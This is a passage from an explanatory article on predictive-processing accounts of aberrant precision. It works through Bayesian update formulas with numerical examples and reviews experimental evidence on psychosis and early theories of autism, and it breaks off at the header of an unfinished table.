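# Aberrant precision in psychosis, autism and functional disorders: can a system's precision estimates misrepresent its own states?

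## What is a precision estimate, and what would make one wrong?

Aberrant precision is a proposed cause of several psychiatric and neurological conditions, including psychosis, autism and functional disorders (bodily symptoms such as weakness, tremor or seizures that no structural disease explains). The proposal comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and revising its predictions when the input differs from them. How much it should revise them depends on the input's reliability, called its precision, which the brain has to estimate. If the brain overestimates the precision of a noisy signal, it will respond to noise as if it were information, and if it underestimates the precision of a reliable one, it will miss real changes. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) list nine groups of conditions to which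 researchers have applied these ideas, from schizophrenia and autism to movement disorders and dementia.

Calling a precision estimate wrong suggests that it misrepresents something, and it seems to be about the reliability of the system's own signals and beliefs. If both are true, the clinical models describe brains that misrepresent their own states.

### Prediction errors and their weights

Predictive processing starts from a generative model, an internal model of how hidden causes in the world produce the signals a system receives. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, describe the usual architecture as a hierarchy in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. The difference between the predicted and received signals, the prediction error, travels upwards, and the higher layer adjusts its estimate to reduce the error.

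Suppose a listener tries to judge where a sound comes from. Before the sound arrives, she expects some locations more than others, and this expectation is the prior. The likelihood is how probable the signal at her ears would be for each possible location. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, her belief after hearing the sound. Here, as in *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013), a "belief" is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, and the person may have no conscious access to it.

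Precision is the inverse of variance, the spread of a distribution around its mean, so a variance of 4 gives a precision of 0.25. Adams and colleagues compare its role to that of the standard error in a t-test. A statistician who finds that a sample mean differs from zero must divide the difference by its standard error to tell how much it matters. If she overestimates the precision of her data, the test statistic comes out too large and she reports effects that do not exist.

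When the prior and the likelihood both have the bell shape of a Gaussian distribution, the posterior follows from an exact formula, which Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, give as the simplest case of their own model. Write μp for the mean of the prior, πp for its precision, s for the signal and πs for the precision of the signal. Then:

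posterior mean = μp + [πs / (πp + πs)] × (s − μp)

posterior precision = πp + πs

The term in round brackets is the prediction error, and the fraction in square brackets is its weight. Engineers call this weight the Kalman gain, and psychologists who study learning call it the learning rate. It approaches 1 when the signal is much more precise than the prior, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the signal, and it approaches 0 when the prior is much more precise.

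Suppose the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and a signal of 10 arrives whose actual precision is also 1. The signal's correct weight is one half, so the correct posterior mean is 5. If the system overestimates the signal's precision as 4, the weight rises to 4/5 and the posterior mean to 8. If it underestimates the precision as 0.25, the weight falls to 1/5 and the posterior mean to 2. The signal, the prior and the prediction error are the same in all three cases.

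| Precision the system uses for the signal | Weight on the prediction error | Posterior mean | Variance the system computes for its posterior | Average squared error over many such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 (too high) | 0.8 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 (too low) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The last column assumes that the prior is accurate, so that true values scatter around 0 with a variance of 1. Both mistakes then reduce accuracy by the same amount, but they affect confidence differently. The system that overrates its signal computes a variance of 0.20 when its squared error averages 0.68, so it is badly overconfident. The system that underrates the signal is slightly underconfident. The mistakes also look different from outside. *Modeling and controlling the body in maladaptive ways*, which applies the same mathematics to sensing one's own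 heart rate, describes an estimate that follows the noise when the weight on sensation is too high and barely responds to real change when the weight is too low.

The posterior mean depends on the two precisions only through their ratio. A system that estimates the signal's precision correctly but sets the precision of its prior at 0.25 also ends at 8. A clinician who sees a patient give sensations too much weight therefore cannot infer from this alone whether the patient's brain overestimates the precision of the sensations or underestimates the precision of the expectations. The posterior precision is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, so measures of confidence could in principle distinguish the two errors.

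### Actual, estimated and posterior precision

The literature often uses "precision" for three different quantities in the example. Actual precision is how tightly signals cluster around the value that produces them. Estimated precision is the number the system puts into the formula. Posterior precision is the formula's output, the sharpness of the belief after the update. Because the formula adds its two inputs, an error in the estimated precision carries over into the posterior precision, so a system can become more certain without having learned anything more.

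Mikhael, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, show how an animal's estimate of precision might differ from the actual precision. They divide a task into an encoding stage, in which the brain stores a noisy record of an interval or a reward, and a decoding stage, in which it combines the record with its prior. The noise at encoding determines the record's actual precision, which the brain must estimate at decoding, perhaps much later. They hypothesize that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger, tracks the average reward in a situation and governs precision at both stages. When the animal returns to the situation, the dopamine level returns too, and the estimate matches the record's actual precision. If an experimenter raises dopamine only during decoding, the estimate becomes too high, and the animal relies more heavily on a record that is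 no more precise than before. Mikhael and colleagues call this "precision miscalibration", and they show that performance in their model is best when decoding uses the actual precision of encoding.

Experiments on people give some evidence that estimated precision can change while actual precision stays the same. In *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, experimenters led participants to expect stronger or weaker visual signals, then showed them signals of identical strength. Participants who expected strong signals reported more confidence in two experiments and more vivid percepts in a third, but they were no more accurate. This suggests that the brain bases its precision estimates partly on learned expectations about reliability. However, the experiments relied on participants' reports, and reported confidence is not a direct measure of the weight in the update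 formula. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that precision and beliefs about precision, including subjective confidence, can dissociate in behaviour.

### How a system could learn the right value

No signal arrives with a label that gives its precision. A system can, however, learn the value from its own record of errors. Millidge and colleagues derive the rule from the quantity that predictive coding minimises, the free energy. For a single prediction error ε with precision π, and leaving out constants, this quantity is

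πε² − ln π

The first part of the sum grows with π, so large errors push the estimate of precision down. The second part grows as π shrinks towards zero, which stops the system from minimising the sum by treating every signal as worthless. Averaged over many signals, the sum is lowest when π equals 1 divided by the mean squared error. A system that minimises it therefore settles on a precision that matches the observed spread of its prediction errors, and gradually adjusts the estimate if that spread changes.

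The system then has a second kind of error, the gap between the squared errors it expected and those it got. *Precision estimation and second-order errors in cortical circuits* calls these gaps "second-order errors" and proposes a circuit in which synapses learn to correct them using only information available at the synapse. The second-order error in the example above is large. If both precisions were 1, the squared distance between the signal and the prior mean would average 2, but here it is 100. A system able to revise its precisions would have strong grounds to do so.

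Millidge and colleagues point to a tension between this derivation and the way researchers often use precision. An estimate learned in this way is a measurement of variance. Theories of attention treat precision more like a control, which the brain turns up for whatever matters to the current task, and a stimulus can matter greatly whether its variance is high or low. Attention also shifts in a moment, whereas the learning rule works slowly. Millidge and colleagues suggest that expectations about precision might act as priors on it, with the observed variance as the evidence, but they add that nobody has yet worked out the mathematics in full. An estimate that differs from the actual variance is wrong as a measurement, but as a control setting it is wrong, if at all, only because it serves the task badly.

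### Noise and volatility

A large prediction error can come from noise or from a change in the value being estimated. If a sound seems to come from an unexpected place, an echo may have distorted it, or its source may have moved. Noise, which much of the literature calls stochasticity, is the scatter of single observations around a fixed value. Volatility is how fast the value itself changes. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, stress that the two call for opposite responses. The learning rate should fall as noise increases, because each observation is less reliable, and rise as volatility increases, because old observations go out of date faster.

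The Hierarchical Gaussian Filter of Mathys and colleagues, a model that many clinical studies fit to patients' choices, gives volatility a level of its own. The bottom level tracks the quantity of interest, such as the location of the sound. The level above tracks how far that quantity tends to move between one observation and the next, and a further level can track how much this tendency itself changes. Before each new signal the model computes the precision of its prediction as

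1 / (σ + v)

where σ is the variance left over from the last update and v is the movement that the higher level leads it to expect. Mathys and colleagues call σ informational uncertainty, which more data would reduce, and v environmental uncertainty, which comes from a changing world.

The worked example left the well-calibrated system with a posterior variance of 0.5. If the higher level predicts little movement, say v = 0.5, the next prediction has a precision of 1 and the next error gets a weight of one half, as before. If it predicts a lot of movement, say v = 3.5, the precision drops to 0.25 and the weight on the next error rises to 0.8, even though the noise in the signal has not changed. A hierarchy therefore lets precision vary with context, so the listener averages over many sounds in a quiet room and follows the latest one in a busy street. It can also cause errors, because a false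 belief that the world is unstable has the same effect on the posterior mean as overestimating the precision of the senses.

The model updates its volatility estimate by comparing observed with predicted uncertainty. In the first update of the example, the predicted variance was 1. The observed figure is the remaining variance of 0.5 plus the square of the move from 0 to 5, which is 25.5. The ratio of observed to predicted, minus 1, is 24.5. A value of zero would have meant no surprise, and a positive value raises the volatility estimate. But in this version of the model the precision of the sensory signal is fixed, so the model cannot learn from trial to trial that the signal was simply noisier than the fixed value implies.

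Fang and Piray argue that in a large part of computational psychiatry, where models fix the noise, a patient's apparent sensitivity to volatility may be a mixture of responses to volatility and noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, built a model that learns the two together. They are hard to tell apart because both make outcomes more variable. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* explains that the order of the outcomes distinguishes them. Volatility makes successive outcomes more alike, since a value that has moved tends to stay near its new place, while noise makes them less alike.

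On average, people can tell volatility from noise, but some confuse the two. In a preprint, Fang and Piray had 2,532 online participants catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements were the volatility and gusts of wind were the noise, and the experimenters varied them independently over four blocks of trials. As a group, participants learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger. However, 349 of them responded properly to volatility but also raised their learning rate under noise, as if the wind were the bird moving. Another 315 made the opposite error and lowered their learning rate when the bird moved more, while 526 responded properly to both. The criteria were strict, and more than half of the sample fell into none of these three groups.

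In the 2025 study *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants on average raised their learning rate with volatility, but noise had no overall effect on it. When volatility was low, more noise raised the learning rate, whereas an ideal observer would have lowered it. Departures from the ideal observer are therefore common in people not selected for illness. They also show that a system can correctly estimate how much its observations vary while misjudging why they vary.

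### Gain as the proposed carrier

If the brain uses precision estimates, the leading candidate for what carries them is gain, the factor by which a neuron multiplies its input. Raising the gain of a cell that signals prediction error gives the error more influence on the level above, as a higher weight does in the formula. Adams and colleagues place this gain in the superficial pyramidal cells of the cortex, because these cells send connections up the hierarchy. They propose that it is set by NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate and amplify inputs to a cell that is already active, and by the neuromodulators dopamine and acetylcholine, which alter the excitability of cells.

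Researchers have not settled which brain chemical corresponds to which kind of precision. Friston and Parr assign the precision of priors to noradrenaline, that of sensory signals to acetylcholine and that of choices between actions to dopamine. Mathys and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study that does not fit this scheme neatly. In that study, activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain varied with weighted errors about sensory outcomes, and activity in the basal forebrain, a source of acetylcholine, varied with weighted errors about probabilities. A July 2026 review, *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions*, still presents the link between precision and gain as a proposal.

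### From wrong estimates to self-representation

A representation's correctness condition is what would have to be the case for it to be accurate. To use the examples in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article "Mental Representation", the belief that Elvis is dead is correct if Elvis is dead, and the experience of a strawberry as red is correct if the strawberry is red. A state misrepresents when it has such a condition and the world does not meet it. Martínez (2025), in another encyclopedia article with the same title, says that any theory of representation must allow for this kind of failure, and gives the example of a person who takes a white wall to be red.

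Something can malfunction without misrepresenting anything. Martínez notes that a heart is supposed to pump blood and that we say it malfunctions when it does not. A failing heart is not mistaken about anything. A precision estimate, however, has an obvious candidate for a correctness condition, which is that an estimate of 4 is correct if the signal's actual precision is 4. The estimate in the worked example does not meet this condition. Using this condition, one can argue from the clinical models to self-representation in three steps.

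1. In psychosis, autism and functional disorders, patients' precision estimates are wrong.
2. Only something with correctness conditions can be wrong in the sense that matters here, the sense in which a belief is false and a failing heart is not.
3. The correctness conditions of a precision estimate concern the system's own states, namely how reliable its signals and beliefs are.

It follows that these patients' brains misrepresent their own states, and that precision estimates in general are a form of self-representation.

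The first step is an empirical claim. Showing that patients weigh signals differently from other people is not enough to support it, since an unusual estimate may be the right one for an unusual brain or history. The second depends on whether an estimate carried by gain can be false, or is only a setting, like the volume of a radio, which can be too high but not false. Adams and colleagues supply the best-known case for the third. They imagine a driver whose temperature warning light is too sensitive. The light flashes at trivial fluctuations, the garage finds no fault, and the driver begins to suspect the garage and then the guide that recommended it. They consider the primary fault metacognitive, meaning that it lies in a belief about a belief. The driver believes that the light is a precise source for the belief that the engine is overheating. The light is part of the car, but the noise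 in Fang and Piray's task was wind, so it is open to dispute whether an estimate of such noise concerns the system or its surroundings.

Same-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious when it represents itself, without a separate, higher state having to represent it. If ordinary perception contains an estimate of its own reliability, and that estimate can be false, it would be a measurable candidate for the self-representation these theories require. Researchers could then study how it fails in a set of clinical conditions.

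## How do predictive-processing models explain psychosis, and what do the experiments show?

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that occurs in schizophrenia and several other conditions. Its best-known symptoms are hallucinations (perceptions of things that are not there) and delusions (beliefs that a person keeps despite strong evidence against them). In Adams and colleagues' model, both arise because the brain gives its high-level prior beliefs too little precision relative to sensory evidence. In the worked example, the system that underestimated the precision of its prior had this fault.

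### Weak priors and compensation

A person whose priors carry little weight would find the world hard to predict, and small sensory events would seem to need explaining. Adams and colleagues relate this to delusional mood, a state in which patients feel that the world has changed and notice odd coincidences and irrelevant details. They also cite the beads task, in which an experimenter says that 85% of the beads in an urn are one colour and 15% another, then draws beads until the participant decides which colour predominates. Patients with delusions decide after fewer draws. In a version that lets participants see more beads and change their answer, these patients also revise it more readily when the beads contradict it. In both versions, new evidence seems to influence them too much.

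Delusions, however, resist new evidence, whereas weak priors should make beliefs easier to change. Adams and colleagues respond by separating the lasting traits of schizophrenia from the states of acute psychosis. They attribute the traits, which include poor eye tracking, unusual electrical responses to sounds and loss of motivation, to low prior precision. Some of these traits also appear in patients' close relatives, and drugs that block dopamine do little for them. Adams and colleagues suggest that some acute symptoms arise when the brain compensates for low prior precision, either by raising the precision of a high-level belief that would explain its prediction errors or by lowering the precision it assigns to sensory input.

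They find some support for this division in the effects of drugs. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, reproduces most of the traits but does not make people hear voices. Drugs that increase dopamine activity reproduce few of the traits, but dopamine blockers relieve acute symptoms in most patients. Underactive NMDA receptors might therefore lower precision in high-level areas, and the raised dopamine found during acute psychosis in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, might reflect the compensation. This explanation cannot apply to every patient, because those whose symptoms resist dopamine blockers do not show raised dopamine synthesis.

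### Simulating missing sounds and hidden targets

Adams and colleagues tested whether low prior precision could produce some of these traits in a computer model. In one simulation, the model received artificial birdsong. One process controlled the pitch and loudness of each chirp, and a second, about ten times slower, controlled how the pattern of chirps changed. The model had a level for each process, so its second level predicted the order and timing of the chirps. Adams and colleagues then removed the last three chirps and varied the model's precision estimates, expressed as logarithms.

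| Second-level log precision | Sensory log precision | What the model perceived | Prediction error at the first missing chirp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (correct) | 2 (correct) | The song, then a brief illusory chirp at the right time but too low in pitch | Strong |
| 2 (too low) | 2 (correct) | The song without its third chirp, which had been played | Weaker |
| 2 (too low) | −2 (too low) | A sound with roughly the right tempo but the wrong pitch and order, which went on after the song had ended | None |

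The values in the first row match the noise that Adams and colleagues used to generate the song, so the estimates in the other two rows are wrong in the sense defined earlier.

With a precise second level, the model predicts ordinary chirps well and makes a large error when one is missing. With an imprecise second level, ordinary chirps also produce sizeable errors, and the error at a missing chirp is smaller because the sensory evidence of silence resolves it faster. The resulting smaller difference between the two responses matches a common finding in schizophrenia, a reduced mismatch negativity. Mismatch negativity is the extra electrical response, recorded at the scalp, that an unexpected sound evokes in a regular series. On this account, patients detect the unexpected sound but also find the other sounds surprising.

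The last row resembles a hallucination, since the model infers a song when there is only silence. Adams and colleagues compare it with hallucinations caused by organic brain disease. They think the voices heard in schizophrenia are more likely to come from a failure of sensory attenuation, which normally makes a person's own inner speech less intense.

A second simulation concerned smooth pursuit, the slow eye movement that keeps the gaze on a moving target. The model expected its gaze and the target to follow the same invisible point, which moved regularly from side to side. While the target was visible, sensory input could correct errors in this expectation. When the target passed behind a screen, the model relied on the expectation alone. Adams and colleagues lowered the log precision of the second level from −1 to −1.25. The model still tracked the visible target normally, but its gaze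 lagged further behind by the end of each hidden stretch. By the third cycle, the lag was large enough that the eye had to jump rapidly to catch up. Patients with schizophrenia show a similar difficulty when a target disappears.

When Adams and colleagues removed the screen and made the target reverse direction without warning, the model with low prior precision followed it slightly more accurately than the normal model. Patients also show a small advantage in this situation. This match is the stronger evidence for weak priors, because a general problem with attention or eye control would make patients worse at both tasks, whereas weak priors should make them worse only when the prediction is useful.

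Adams and colleagues chose the precision values in their simulations to demonstrate an effect and did not estimate them from patients' data, so the simulations do not show how far patients' precision estimates have fallen. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this literature, the birdsong simulation divides second-level precision by about 1.2 million, and the eye-movement simulation reduces it by 22%. Adams and colleagues say the simulations need empirical validation.

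### What does mismatch negativity measure?

If low prior precision causes both a reduced mismatch negativity and psychotic symptoms, one might expect the two to occur together. Mancini and Nour (2025), in *If Mismatch Negativity Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, call the reduction one of the most replicated findings in schizophrenia, but say studies disagree on whether it correlates with hallucinations and delusions. They discuss a 2025 experiment in which Erickson and colleagues separated hallucinations from illness by comparing 56 people with schizophrenia, 48 controls and 34 people who heard voices often and intensely but functioned normally and did not need care.

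Participants watched a silent film while tones played in groups of six. In one version, each tone usually lasted 100 milliseconds, but one group in eight contained a tone that lasted only 50. In the other, the tones alternated between two pitches, but one group in eight contained a repeated pitch. The second version tests a more abstract expectation, because no single tone is unusual in itself. People with schizophrenia had smaller responses than controls in both versions, most clearly in the first. The healthy voice hearers had normal responses, although their hallucinations were about as severe as the patients'. Response size did not vary with symptom severity in either group.

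Mancini and Nour conclude that the reduction may reflect a more general feature of severe mental illness, such as cognitive impairment. They add that the mechanisms that start hallucinations may differ from those that sustain them, and that healthy voice hearers may not have the same kind of hallucination as patients. Simple tones may also test the wrong level of the hierarchy, since delusions concern people and events. Mancini and Nour recommend experiments with more natural material, such as stories, in which expectations develop over longer periods.

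The result is only weak evidence against the model of Adams and colleagues, because they had already classed reduced mismatch negativity as a trait and did not expect it to rise and fall with acute symptoms. For the same reason, the result cannot support the second half of their account, in which compensation for weak priors leads to hallucinations and delusions. Mancini and Nour worry that predictive coding has so many adjustable parts that its supporters can make it fit almost any result.

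### Strong priors and conditioned hallucinations

A rival account explains hallucinations by priors that are too precise. If someone strongly expects a voice and gives little weight to the sensory evidence of silence, the posterior may favour a voice. In 2019 Corlett and colleagues called strong priors "a critical elicitor of hallucinations". *The role of expectancies and emotional load in false auditory perceptions* quotes them in support of its own finding that expectations increased false perceptions in patients.

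When a person speaks or moves, the brain normally predicts the sensory result and attenuates it. According to the weak-prior account, if this prediction is too weak, the person may experience their own inner speech as coming from someone else. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, cite evidence for this view, including a study in which the brains of patients with more severe hallucinations attenuated predictable touch less. However, *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes the evidence linking hallucinations to faulty predictions of speech as inconsistent.

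Much of the evidence for strong priors comes from conditioned hallucinations, a method that Ellson devised in the 1940s, according to *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*. The best-known modern version is a 2017 study by Powers, Mathys and Corlett. In the procedure described in *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk*, participants repeatedly see a checkerboard paired with a tone that is hard to hear. They press a button to say whether they heard the tone, holding it down longer the more confident they are. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the checkerboard appears without the tone increasingly often. Reporting a tone on these trials is, in effect, a conditioned hallucination.

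Powers and his colleagues tested four groups to separate hallucinations from psychosis: people with a psychotic illness who hallucinated, people with a psychotic illness who did not, healthy voice hearers, and controls. All participants confidently reported some tones that had not been played, but people with a history of clinically significant hallucinations did so much more often. The researchers fitted the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter to the participants' responses. Mancini and Nour report that hallucinations were associated with stronger perceptual priors, whether or not the person was ill. Psychosis was instead associated with beliefs about volatility that changed less during the task, regardless of hallucinations.

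*Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* notes that Kafadar and colleagues later found stronger conditioned hallucinations in people at high risk of psychosis. The effect therefore seems to occur across several groups, but it does not show whether the priors are too precise or the sensory signals too imprecise. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* treats both as ways for prior beliefs to dominate, and in the birdsong simulation a fall in sensory precision produced the false song. The two camps therefore partly agree on the last step towards a hallucination, even though Adams and colleagues start from weak priors.

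It is also unclear which expectation is too strong. Participants in the conditioning task learn their expectation from the experiment, but *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* cites studies suggesting that people prone to hallucinations may have a general expectation of hearing speech in noise. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* finds a problem with both ideas. The paper first models a strong prior as slow learning, so that the simulated listener holds on to its expectations when the evidence changes, but this model fails the paper's criteria for explaining hallucinations. It then considers a listener who starts out expecting too many signals. If such a listener learns normally, the bias should fade during the task, but patients with hallucinations keep reporting too many signals even when the true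 rate stays at one half.

The strength of priors may also vary over time within one person. The experiments in *Dynamic predictive templates in perception* linked false alarms (reports of a signal that was not there) to periods of several minutes in which perception relied more on previous experience and less on current input. If hallucinations work the same way, an average over a whole session could miss the periods when they are more likely.

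### Weak priors below and strong priors above

Sterzer and colleagues proposed that both accounts could be true, each at a different level of the hierarchy. Low-level priors, which concern simple features such as the direction of a movement, would be too weak. The brain would compensate by giving too much weight to high-level priors, which concern more abstract things such as other people's intentions. A delusion could be one of these high-level priors, and would then influence what the person perceives, so that perception would seem to confirm it.

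This would help to explain why delusions last. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, found 74 published accounts that address this question, but only two that focus on it. They describe the proposal of Sterzer and colleagues and another that separates two phases. In the first, the person's model of the world is uncertain and open to a new explanation, and in the second, the new belief has become strong. Many of the other accounts do not rely on precision. For example, a person who believes that her neighbours want to hurt her may avoid them, and so never learn that they are harmless.

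*Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* tested perceptual priors and higher-level cognitive priors in healthy controls, people with an at-risk mental state (early signs that can precede psychosis) and people in their first episode of psychosis. Perceptual priors were weaker in the at-risk group than in the first-episode group, with some evidence that they were also weaker than in controls. Cognitive priors were stronger in the first-episode group than in either of the other groups.

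These findings show that the level of the prior matters, but they only partly fit the idea that strong high-level priors compensate for weak low-level ones. If they do, the same people should have both. The weak perceptual priors instead appeared mainly in the at-risk group, and the strong cognitive priors in the first-episode group. Perceptual priors might be weak at first and then recover, though Adams and colleagues regard weak priors as a lasting trait. Within the first-episode group, people who used perceptual priors less reported more perceptual abnormalities, the opposite of what the strong-prior account of hallucinations would predict.

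### Why one delusion and not another?

Parrott objects in *Delusional Predictions and Explanations* that even if the precision estimates of a person with a delusion are wrong in one of these ways, this leaves open why she believes what she does. One of his examples is the Capgras delusion, in which a woman might believe that an impostor who looks exactly like her mother has taken her mother's place. People with this delusion lack the usual bodily arousal at the sight of a familiar face. If the brain predicts this arousal, its absence will produce a prediction error. Some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes also lack the arousal but have no delusion. Parrott accepts that a difference in precision could explain this, since the same error might cause a major revision of beliefs only in someone whose brain overestimates the error's precision.

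Parrott's objection depends on what one wants to explain. He imagines that he usually spends his holidays in Spain but this year goes to Greece. Saying that Spain has become too expensive explains why he did not go there, but not why he chose Greece over Italy or over staying at home. In the same way, a precise prediction error may explain why the woman stops believing that she is looking at her mother, but not why she comes to believe that she is looking at an impostor. She could instead have concluded that her mother had changed her appearance or that she herself had a brain injury, or she could have suspended judgement.

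A modeller can fill this gap by giving the impostor hypothesis a high prior probability. Parrott replies that whatever caused this prior is then part of the explanation. He adds that the brain cannot consider every hypothesis, so it must somehow generate a limited set, and most people's set would never include an impostor. Predictive-processing theorists often say that the brain learns its priors from experience, but it is hard to see what experience would teach someone that her mother is an impostor.

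Parrott suggests three ways in which the brain might go wrong when it generates hypotheses. It might fail to filter out implausible candidates. It might generate too few candidates, run through them quickly and have to invent stranger ones. Or a very large and precise error might discredit all the existing candidates at once, so that the brain considers any new idea. A wrong precision estimate could contribute to the first and third. Parrott admits, however, that none of the three explains how the person comes to think of the strange idea.

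A possible reply is that strange hypotheses are normal. Rappe and Wilkinson, in *Counterfactual cognition and psychosis*, argue that healthy brains constantly generate hypotheses that do not describe the actual world, because planning, imagination and even ordinary perception depend on them. Seeing an apple as real, for example, partly involves expecting what would happen if one bit into it. On their view, psychosis sometimes involves treating such a hypothesis as a description of reality. This would help explain where odd ideas come from, but not why a patient mistakes one of them for fact and not another.

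The review by Lincoln and colleagues suggests where some of the content of delusions might come from. Delusions tend to concern common human fears and desires, and healthy people often have paranoid or supernatural beliefs too. Several of the models they review also give a role to negative beliefs about oneself and others. Someone who already distrusts people can arrive at the idea of a plot against her without an unusual mechanism. This explanation works better for persecutory delusions than for Parrott's stranger cases, such as a woman who believed that houses were putting thoughts into her head.

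The objection therefore limits what precision can explain but does not refute the models. Parrott himself says that a partial explanation is no reason to abandon the framework, and that rival theories also have to explain how people arrive at delusional ideas. He also doubts that precision is involved in every delusion. Some patients paralysed after a stroke insist that they can move the paralysed arm, and he suggests that in such cases the brain may produce no error signal, which would leave nothing for a precision estimate to weight.

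### Conflicting results in people prone to psychosis

Many recent experiments avoid the complications of illness and medication by testing healthy people who report mild psychosis-like experiences. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (Tarasi and Romei, July 2026) reports two such experiments. In the first, 80 people judged whether faint grey circles were present in a checkerboard. In the second, 62 other people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Before each trial, a cue told them how likely each answer was, such as a 70% chance that a target would appear. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that everyone would be right about 70% of the time.

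In both tasks, people with more psychosis-like experiences relied less on the stimulus and more on the cue. The regression results imply that a participant one standard deviation above the mean gave the stimulus about 10% less weight and the cue about 13% more in the first task, and about 8% less and 27% more in the second. These participants were also worse at telling the stimuli apart. Their reliance on the cue is therefore consistent with strong priors, but Tarasi and Romei acknowledge that it may also be a sensible response to poor sensory evidence. In that case, their precision estimates could be unusual but correct.

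The effect of earlier trials differed between the tasks. In the detection task, participants generally leaned away from what the previous trial had shown, but high scorers did so less. In the motion task, high scorers tended to switch away from their own previous answer. Tarasi and Romei suggest that this switching might reflect an exaggerated estimate of volatility. The evidence for a difference between the tasks is modest. Different people did each task, the first group had higher scores on average, and one of the two comparisons reached significance only with a one-tailed test.

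Other studies have found the opposite effect. Goodwin and colleagues, cited by Tarasi and Romei, tested two large samples and found that people with more psychosis-like experiences gave too much weight to sensory information because their priors were less precise. Stuke and colleagues found that people prone to delusions relied less on priors when judging moving dots, and Schaub and colleagues found a similar pattern with sounds. Eckert and colleagues used the same probabilities for images and sounds, and found that people prone to psychosis relied more on priors for the images but not for the sounds.

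Some of this disagreement may come from differences in method. Tarasi and Romei kept stimulus strength constant, whereas most studies that found greater reliance on the senses varied it, which measures more directly how much weight people give to evidence. The studies also used different questionnaires, which may pick out different people. In the motion task, for instance, people who scored highly on unusual perceptual experiences, the scale closest to hallucinations, showed no clear increase in reliance on the cue. Tarasi and Romei conclude that psychosis does not fit on a single scale from weak to strong priors.

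Reviews of the field show the same uncertainty. Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026), in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, attribute schizophrenia to excessive weight on priors, but support this with simulations in which the modellers reduced the precision of priors. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which patients had weaker connections from the frontal to the visual cortex and, unlike controls, did not strengthen them when stimuli became predictable. This suggests that patients use their predictions too little. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* points out that researchers have few direct measures of the brain processes thought to carry predictions and errors, which leaves the models poorly constrained. The experiments support altered weighting of priors and sensory evidence in some tasks, but the results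 are inconsistent about its direction and the level of the hierarchy at which it occurs.

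## Do autistic people misjudge how reliable or changeable the world is?

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition. Its features include difficulty with social communication, unusual responses to sensation, narrow interests and a strong preference for routine. Older theories usually tried to explain only one of these features. Since 2012 several researchers have proposed that they all arise because an autistic person's brain relies too much on current sensory input and too little on what it has learned. Sensations might then be overwhelming because expectation does little to soften them. Social situations would be hard to read because interpreting an ambiguous remark or glance takes background knowledge. Keeping to a routine would be a way to avoid surprises.

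Adams and colleagues trace psychosis to much the same imbalance, so the imbalance alone cannot explain why someone has one condition rather than the other. Accounts of autism are more specific, and they disagree about which quantity the brain gets wrong.

### Four proposed errors

Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr made the first proposal in 2012, suggesting that autistic people's priors have too little precision because the brain either builds them poorly or uses them poorly. In a lecture summary from the Collège de France, *Changement d'a priori*, Pellicano describes the result as a tendency to perceive the world "as it really is". *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* (2018) illustrates this with the hollow side of a mask, which most people see as a face bulging towards them because they have a strong, normally correct prior that faces are convex. Someone with a weaker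 prior would be more likely to see that the mask is hollow, and some studies have found autistic people less susceptible to illusions.

Van de Cruys and colleagues (2014) proposed that autistic brains treat prediction errors as highly precise in every context. Most people learn to ignore some errors, such as the crackle on a bad telephone line. Someone who could not would form priors that fit past details too closely to help in new situations. Angeletos Chrysaitis (2025), in *Examining and Extending Bayesian Theories of Autism*, points out that on this account autistic people should differ from others only where others give sensory input low precision.

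In the same year, Lawson, Rees and Friston proposed that sensory precision is too high relative to the precision of priors. They allowed that either could be at fault, but leaned slightly towards the senses. A 2016 experiment by Karaminis and colleagues shows how their proposal differs from Pellicano and Burr's. Participants reproduced time intervals, a task in which answers drift towards the average of the intervals already presented. The answers of the 23 autistic participants drifted more than those of the 23 controls, which suggests that expectation influenced them more. Karaminis and colleagues explained this by priors that were too imprecise, combined with sensory information that was even less precise. This agrees with Pellicano and Burr about the priors, but it makes the ratio of sensory to prior precision too low, not too high as Lawson, Rees and Friston proposed.

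In 2017 Palmer and colleagues suggested that autistic people overestimate volatility. Lawson, Mathys and Rees (2017) reported a supporting experiment in *Adults with autism overestimate the volatility of the sensory environment*. Someone who thinks the rules keep changing has good reason to distrust what she learned under the old ones. Her priors would be weak, but only because she believes the world is volatile. She should also be less surprised than other people by unexpected events. If prediction errors always had high precision, as Van de Cruys and colleagues proposed, every violation of her expectations would instead count heavily.

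| What the brain gets wrong | Predicted learning rate | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
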